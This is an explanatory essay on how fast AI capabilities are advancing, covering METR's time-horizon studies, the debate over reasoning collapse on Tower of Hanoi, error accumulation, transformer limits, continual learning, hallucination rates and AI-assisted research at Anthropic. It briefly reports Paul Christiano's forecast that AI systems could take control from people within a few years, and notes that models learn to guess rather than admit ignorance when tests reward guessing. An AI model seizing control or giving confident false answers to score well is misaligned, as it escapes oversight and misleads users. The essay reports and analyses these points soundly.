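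METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a follow-up with newer tools, which estimated that developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though both estimates were also compatible with a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks for which they thought AI would be most useful. The true benefit was therefore probably larger. The first trial is still good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down and that people misjudge how much time AI saves them, but it no longer supports the general claim that AI slows such developers down.

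### From half the tasks to a whole job

A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are near GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed third. An employer who knew in advance which tasks GPT-5 would always complete could hand those over completely, but they can't be identified from the horizon.

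Whether a model that succeeds 50% of the time is useful depends on how long its work takes to check. In an invented example, a task takes an employee five hours, and the model gets it right half the time. If the employee can check the result in 30 minutes and redoes the failures, the average falls to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 3$ hours, a saving of 40%. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to 5.5 hours, which is slower than working without the model. At 80% success and with the 30-minute check, the average is 1.5 hours. One employee could then do the work of three, and some people might well lose their jobs, but somebody would still have to check every result and do the tasks the model fails.

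Replacing the last employee requires success rates that METR can't yet measure. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about 7 seconds with the original figures and 46 seconds with the corrected ones. Neither number is very reliable, since METR says that a 99% horizon would need many more short tasks and would be very sensitive to faulty ones. Employees make mistakes too, but they usually notice when they are stuck and ask someone, whereas METR gives credit only for finishing the task.

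Many jobs also include deciding what to do. In its November update, METR tested this by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that researchers need to do much more work of this kind. Two types of task are too few to show how far behind the models are, and judging an evaluation's usefulness is partly a matter of taste. The result is still some evidence against reading a week-long horizon as the ability to do a week of a researcher's work, because these tasks come from METR's own work.

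## Limits blamed on the architecture

The length of task that AI can finish has been doubling every few months, but the doubling would have to stop if the design of LLMs limits what they can do. Almost every LLM is a transformer, a neural network in which each token passes through the same fixed stack of layers. Critics have blamed this architecture for accuracy that collapses on hard puzzles, small errors that add up, a ceiling on computation, and an inability to learn on the job. If a weakness comes from training instead, developers may be able to fix it without replacing the network, and the trend could continue.

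### Puzzles that suddenly become too hard

The best-known evidence for a collapse is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to help. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never place a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 8 disks need 255. The models had to write out every move without using tools, and a simulator checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

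Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time. At 7 or 8 disks the reasoning models began to fail, and their accuracy soon fell to about zero. Versions of the same models without reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, fell behind on harder ones, and then collapsed too. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning than they had on easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. Surprisingly, models failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt gave them the solution method and they only had to follow it.

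The researchers concluded that these models' reasoning ability does not generalise beyond a certain complexity. That conclusion would be wrong if performance collapsed because of how the researchers ran the test, or because of something other than reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found one clear mistake in Apple's paper. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple had marked the models as failing those versions. Apple's revised paper drops them and points out that the models it tested already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela,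 Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable versions. It had little trouble with three pairs, or even with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work.

Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. He estimated that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the 8-disk solution needs only about 2,550. He argued that models stop early to avoid a long answer, and one model did write that it was stopping for this reason. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in the 8-disk puzzle typically came around move 40, long before length should matter. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, it still began to fail at around 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of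 Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) put the limit at roughly 7 or 8 disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have memorised it. Still, his test suggests that the models had the method but went wrong in carrying it out.

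A small, constant chance of error on each move would be enough to cause a collapse like the one in Apple's paper, because every added disk doubles the number of moves. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution for two invented error rates.

| Disks | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
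| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that the models couldn't recite a known solution. Accuracy collapsed as in Apple's experiment, and the curve matched what an accumulation of small random errors would produce. Shojaee and colleagues had already rejected a related explanation, that the models fail because they pick tokens partly at random. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, its accuracy collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. But that setting removes only the randomness in the choice, and the network can still give the highest probability to a wrong move.

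Accumulated errors don't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks, whereas a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both cases. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which similarly varied the difficulty of puzzles, also reports limits that depend on complexity. Apple's result is good evidence that the models of early 2025 couldn't carry out a long procedure exactly. It is much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason, especially since the study didn't include people, many of whom would also make mistakes if they had to write down 255 moves with no pegs to look at.

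### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, had turned the accumulation of errors into a general argument in 2023. An LLM produces its answer one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

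If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer only 0.7% of the time. LeCun concluded that LLMs that generate answers one token at a time are "doomed".

If this were right, reasoning models would almost never succeed, because they often write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. At the same error rate, the chance of writing 20,000 tokens without an error would be about two in a billion. The formula follows from its assumptions, so at least one of them must be wrong for these models. Either their error rate is much lower, or they recover from errors, or both.

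*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives a word and has to add that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the total after both is −28. Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly. But without written reasoning, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 totals right.

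The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were no better. A network trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate therefore underestimated how often such models make errors later in a task.

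Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or that removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the input helped. Both explanations concern how developers train and run the network, which was still a transformer.

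They also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and permanent, it made about one in 10,000 steps. Under LeCun's assumptions, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln (1-e)}$$

For a 50% chance of completing the whole task ($s = 50\%$), an error rate of 1% per step allows 69 steps, 0.1% allows 693 and 0.01% allows 6,931. Improving accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long. The formula LeCun used to argue against LLMs can therefore also explain how METR's time horizons could grow so fast.

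Catching errors has a similar effect. Suppose a model makes an error on one step in 1,000 but catches and repairs 90% of its errors. Only one step in 10,000 then goes permanently wrong, and the chance of completing 5,000 steps rises from 0.7% to 61%. If the model catches 99%, the chance is 95%. Even then, the chance falls exponentially as steps are added, and at 500,000 steps it is back to 0.7%. To keep succeeding as tasks get longer, a system has to catch a larger share of its errors.

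*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that avoiding errors in a very long task can cost surprisingly little. Its system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and each call to the model covered one move. The prompt gave the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The software discarded overlong or badly formatted replies and repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

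If a single reply is correct with probability $p$, and the correct answer has one main rival, the correct one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

where $k$ is the lead it needs. With $p = 0.999$ and a lead of three votes, a step fails about once in a billion times, so the whole puzzle succeeds about 99.9% of the time. A lead of four would be enough for a task a thousand times longer. The researchers also found that the error rate on a single step stayed about the same as they added disks. This supports the view that the models in Apple's experiment failed because the answer was long, not because an individual move was too hard.

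Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent and the right answer is the most common one, so it can't fix a mistake that the model usually makes. The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Someone writing a business plan has no list of a million steps, and two good paragraphs will rarely match word for word, so there may be no matching answers to count. Errors don't have to make long tasks impossible, but voting suits tasks that someone already knows how to break up.

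### LeCun's case for world models

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun has since left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs, and still thinks LLMs are a dead end. A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, including how the system's own actions would affect it. AMI Labs uses a design called a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which predicts a compact description of what comes next instead of every detail. If such a system is shown a glass sliding off a table, it should predict that the glass will fall and probably break, but it needn't predict where each splinter will land.

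His argument in 2026 is mostly about the physical world. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said in October that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but most real-world information is much less so. He pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

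He also compares the amount of text a large model trains on with the amount of visual data a young child receives. *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, a Vietnamese news report, gives his figures. A large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 megabytes per second the eyes have sent the brain roughly 100 terabytes. The comparison shows that text is a small part of what a person could learn from, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs the rest. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so much of the visual data is repetition. People born blind get almost none of it and are as intelligent as anyone else, although they learn a lot by touching and moving things.

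LeCun's examples are good evidence that LLMs fall short of AGI if the definition includes physical skill, but much weaker evidence if it covers only cognitive tasks. He also now accepts that LLMs do well in two fields that require very long chains of correct steps. Someone could refute his present claim by building a system around an LLM that learns a new household task about as quickly as a child. Such a system might also contain a world model, in which case both sides could claim the result as support.

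### What a fixed stack of layers can compute

Another argument relies on theorems instead of experiments. A transformer with 100 layers does 100 rounds of processing to produce each token, whether the question is "What is 2 + 2?" or a hard problem in logistics. Some problems seem to need more consecutive steps as they get larger. If so, a fixed number of layers must eventually be too few.

The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in 2023 for transformers that answer immediately and store their internal numbers with limited precision, which may grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. They proved that such a transformer can compute only what threshold circuits of constant depth can compute. These circuits are networks of yes-or-no gates, each of which switches on if enough of its inputs are on. A circuit can get wider as the input grows, but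 its number of layers stays the same.

Circuits of this kind can add, multiply and sort, because they can do many parts of the work simultaneously. They probably can't keep track of five cups while someone swaps them in pairs many times. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the one before, and nobody knows a way to combine a long list of swaps in a fixed number of rounds. Most experts believe none exists, but no one has proved it. If they are right, every transformer that has to answer immediately will fail when the list of swaps is long enough.

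The result doesn't specify how long a list must be before a given network fails, so a large network could in principle handle every list that anyone would ever give it. The result also applies only to answers produced without intermediate steps. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap only has to make one swap at a time, because every line it writes becomes input for the next. With 1,000 written steps, a 100-layer network can do 100,000 rounds of processing in sequence.

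In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the written steps add to what a transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly idealised transformer can solve the cups problem and every other problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a manageable problem. Problems beyond that are out of reach for practically any computer or person.

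So the theorems don't support the claim that transformers are too weak to be generally intelligent. But the positive result shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

Experiments suggest that trained models fall well short of the theoretical ceiling when they can't write out steps. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large models, couldn't add more than six numbers from the list when they had to answer immediately. But a constant-depth circuit can add many numbers, so the theorem doesn't explain this failure. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best models could reliably follow a chain of only 5 or 6 links without writing anything down. On one of its benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 20 to 28 points when the prompt repeated the question, although on another it lost 16 to 19. Repeating a question adds no layers, so on the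 first benchmark the network had not been using its full capacity.

### Learning after training

An LLM's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. If a user corrects a mistake on Monday, the correction stays in the context window, the text the model can take in at once, for the rest of the conversation, and does not change the parameters. The harness can save a note and put it back into the context on Tuesday, but the model will have no memory of anything from Monday that the note leaves out.

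The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that LLMs can't do most jobs because they don't learn on the job. He had spent about 100 hours trying to get them to help with work such as rewriting transcripts, and rated the results 5 out of 10. A new employee might start at the same level, but after six months of feedback would have learned from mistakes and know what Patel liked, while the model would still be at 5. Patel compared working with an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. He guessed that AI would learn on the job as easily as people do by about 2032.

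A model that keeps getting better at a job for months without changes to its parameters could refute his claim. Some people think that long contexts and good notes will be enough for this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might turn out not to be a barrier. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 English words, so a model could begin every task having just read what would take a person around 50 hours to read. Better memory in the harness also eliminated most of GPT-6 Astra's failures on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

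This reply is strongest where the relevant experience is already written down, as in much of software development, and weaker for skills that people can't easily describe. An editor may know that a sentence is wrong for a magazine without being able to give a rule that would catch the next one. Long contexts also require a lot of computation because the standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so reading ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

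The alternative, changing the parameters while the model is in use, is technically easy, but networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. In October 2025 researchers at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. When they retrained all the parameters in the ordinary way, its score on the old questions fell by 89%. When they updated only a small set of memory parameters especially relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

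In SEAL, a method from a group at MIT in June 2025, a model writes study notes on a passage it is given, and software then trains the model on those notes. Reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of notes that lead to better answers later. When the model could no longer see the passages, it answered 47% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But it still forgot earlier passages after a series of such updates. In January 2026, another MIT group used a model as its own teacher. A copy with a worked example in its context guides a copy without one until the second copy can do the task unaided. This caused less forgetting than ordinary training on examples and let one model learn several skills in turn.

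Companies have begun to sell a simpler version. One is Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees. According to Inc. Russia, it connects to a customer's work software, collects feedback on an open model's output and automatically retrains the model on it. Its customers include Harvey, which uses the platform to train models to analyse contracts. Trajectory's founders compare base models to very clever graduate students in their first job, and say the economy pays more for thirty years of experience. Inc. Russia does not report how much the models improve. This retraining also falls short of Patel's standard, since an employee can change after a single conversation. But it shows that keeping parameters fixed is partly a choice, which developers make because they can test one model thoroughly and serve it to millions of people.

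### How often models state falsehoods

Critics often count hallucination as another limit of the architecture, because a network that predicts plausible text has no separate process for checking whether the text is true. This claim would be doubtful if models of the same design began to make far fewer false statements. Independent measurements show a decline, but its size depends on the test.

The company Vectara asks models to summarise documents and counts the summaries that contain something the document doesn't support. In November 2023, 3% of GPT-4's summaries did. By spring 2025 the best model's rate was 0.7%. Vectara then switched to longer and harder documents, and several leading reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rates above 10%. The earlier decline was real, but the original test had become too easy to show how much of the problem remained.

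Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests them on difficult factual questions without web search. Its hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model can lower its rate by admitting that it doesn't know. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 50% three months later. Both answered a little over half of the questions correctly, so false answers fell from about 40% of all questions to a little over 20%. Because the questions are difficult, the figures don't measure how often the models are wrong in everyday use, and they predate Astra.

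Since the share of correct answers hardly changed, the improvement must have come mainly from declining to answer more often. This fits an explanation that Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave in September 2025. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Models trained and selected on such tests learn to guess. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

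Judging models by accuracy alone can favor a model that gives far more wrong answers. In OpenAI's own figures for a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly but only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the other 52%.

### What belongs to the network and what to the training

Some of these limits have turned out to depend more on training than on architecture. Transformers that answer at once tend to repeat their own mistakes, while similar networks trained to reason first can ignore them. Models also guess less when guessing is rewarded less. The fixed number of layers is a property of the network itself, but writing out intermediate steps gets around it, though this takes more time and money. LeCun's formula also no longer supports his conclusion that long answers must fail, although no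 model is yet reliable enough to do a long task without checks.

The strongest remaining objection to the trend claim is that models don't learn on the job. Such learning may not require a new kind of network, because the MIT experiments updated ordinary transformers. But more pretraining and reinforcement learning before release won't provide it by themselves, since both stop before the job begins. So the sceptical majority in the AAAI survey could be right about scaling even if the first AGI is a transformer.

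It is less clear how much such learning helps. METR's maintainers fixed their own software much faster than outside contractors did, so experience with a particular project can help a great deal. A model that reads the whole project before every task may get part of that advantage without learning anything permanently. Researchers could measure how much by giving a model with good notes and a new employee the same job for six months and comparing their progress. A test of a few hours, or even a working week, is too short to show the difference Patel is worried about.

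## AI systems that help to build AI

At their usual pace, researchers may need many years to build models that learn on the job. If AI systems take over much of the research, they could close this gap and others quickly, and AI would improve faster than past trends suggest. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months. Without that automation, progress will still depend on how much money and how many chips and people companies can add.

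### When the feedback speeds up

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or faster ones, on the same chips, and these researchers can then improve the software again. But people tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Economists summarise this balance with a number, $r$. Each time the total research done so far doubles, software efficiency (how much a company gets out of a given amount of computation) doubles $r$ times.

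Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last one did. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

If $r = 1.2$, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 11% less time. If $r = 0.7$, the next doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 35% longer. The table shows three rounds, assuming that the first takes 12 months.

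| Doubling of software efficiency | Time if $r = 1.2$ | Time if $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 months | 16.2 months |
| Third | 9.5 months | 21.7 months |

Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows without stopping if $r$ is below 1. With $r = 1.2$, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about nine years. That is impossible, so $r$ would have to fall at some point, but efficiency could rise a lot before then.

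Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that $r$ was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 34 months at the bottom of that range and 7 months at the top. The estimates are too uncertain for us to know whether the feedback would speed up.

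The condition is harder to meet while people still do part of the work, or while research has to wait for experiments. If each doubling of software efficiency made research only 50% faster, the next doubling would take 19% longer than the last, even with $r = 1.2$.

### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the data and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such extrapolations depend heavily on the type of curve chosen. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 92%.

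Even if Claude instantly did the 26% of the research it leads, and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast overall. Any larger gain would have to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead.

OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters because OpenAI's own figures for October show its agents completing only 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

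Kirgis and colleagues tested agents with less direction in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people may be hard to please on questions they have worked on themselves. But METR's researchers were similarly unimpressed when they asked models to design new evaluations.

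The agents seem to lack what is often called research taste, a sense of which questions and experiments are worth the effort. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it unclear whether today's training methods can produce the kind of leap that led to the transformer. The company also argues that such leaps come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work that Claude already does well. If so, AI could speed up research a lot before it has any taste, but people would still have to choose the direction.

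A rather indirect estimate of the speed-up comes from counting code. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa used a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, to estimate what that means for a researcher's total output:

$$\text{gain in output} = M^{\beta}$$

Here $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. With $M = 8$, a researcher gets 2.8 times as much done if $\beta = 0.5$, and more than twice as much for any $\beta$ above one third.

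Kwa assumes that each line of new code is as good and as concise as the code people used to write. This assumption may be too generous. If half of the new code at Anthropic were padding, $M$ would be 4 and the gain would be 2.

Making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments need chips as well as people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if staff worked about 5 times as fast. By its reading of the AI Futures Project's model, staff would have to work about 8 times as fast for progress to double. If progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, then under these two estimates Kwa's 2.8-fold increase in staff speed would make progress 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

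Anthropic's own public estimate in August was higher but vague, describing a substantial speed-up from AI that was less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number.

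### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR could read the private version because it was investigating the company's pace of progress from the inside. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

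The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

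METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it today. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

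METR also found that people were still doing the research with AI's help, and that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and one employee's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

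A rough calculation supports METR's caution. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Using the same conversion as before, staff would have to work 3.5 to 5 times as fast to produce that speedup, which is much less than 12 times. Such an overestimate wouldn't be surprising, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

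### How far to trust the doubling

Outsiders cannot fully check the result. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed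 the person's work.

The part that METR could publish is sensitive to the method. The estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests either that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The estimate depends heavily on the rate of progress before October 2025. If AECI had risen by 10 points a year before then and by 19 points a year since, the acceleration would be 1.9, but if the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, it would be 1.4.

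A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals. Epoch AI's index of the best public models rose a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. The evidence from those models is the newest, but it covers only a few months at one company, and outsiders can't test the models.

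Faster progress doesn't always mean that AI is doing more of the research. Epoch AI traced the earlier acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models, which people invented. Revenue can also speed up progress, because it pays for more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. METR's finding on training compute makes extra chips an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's faster progress over the past year, but revenue could speed up progress later even if AI never learned to do research alone.

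Naam's objection that AI does far better on benchmarks than in real work applies here too, since AECI is built from benchmarks. METR agrees that the index's focus on checkable tasks could exaggerate the acceleration, and adds that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates have risen further recently and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

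We also can't tell from a twofold speed-up whether $r$ is above 1. Giving every researcher a capable assistant could double the pace once, after which progress might settle at the new speed or slow down as ideas got harder to find. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. The evidence for self-sustaining feedback would be more convincing if the pace kept rising while the number of people and chips grew no faster than before.

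The doubling matters for policy even if it goes no further. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Forecasts of different things

Many forecasters moved their dates forward after METR's report. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published an update that Mowshowitz quotes. All of its forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system able to take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected it around 2030. They put the chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar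 work, will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%. METR's report was their biggest source, so their forecast shouldn't count as independent support for it. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three Hinton Lectures in November. His forecast is about danger rather than general intelligence. He expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. He sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years, and some risk within 6 to 12 months. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be about even. He says this number is only his opinion, because no quantitative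 model or record of similar cases supports it.

Other forecasts are older. Kwa's simple model of automation appeared in METR's *Notes* in February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The Metaculus dates are from late July.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can take over AI research | probably 2027 |
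| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kwa | 99% automation of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Metaculus | "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
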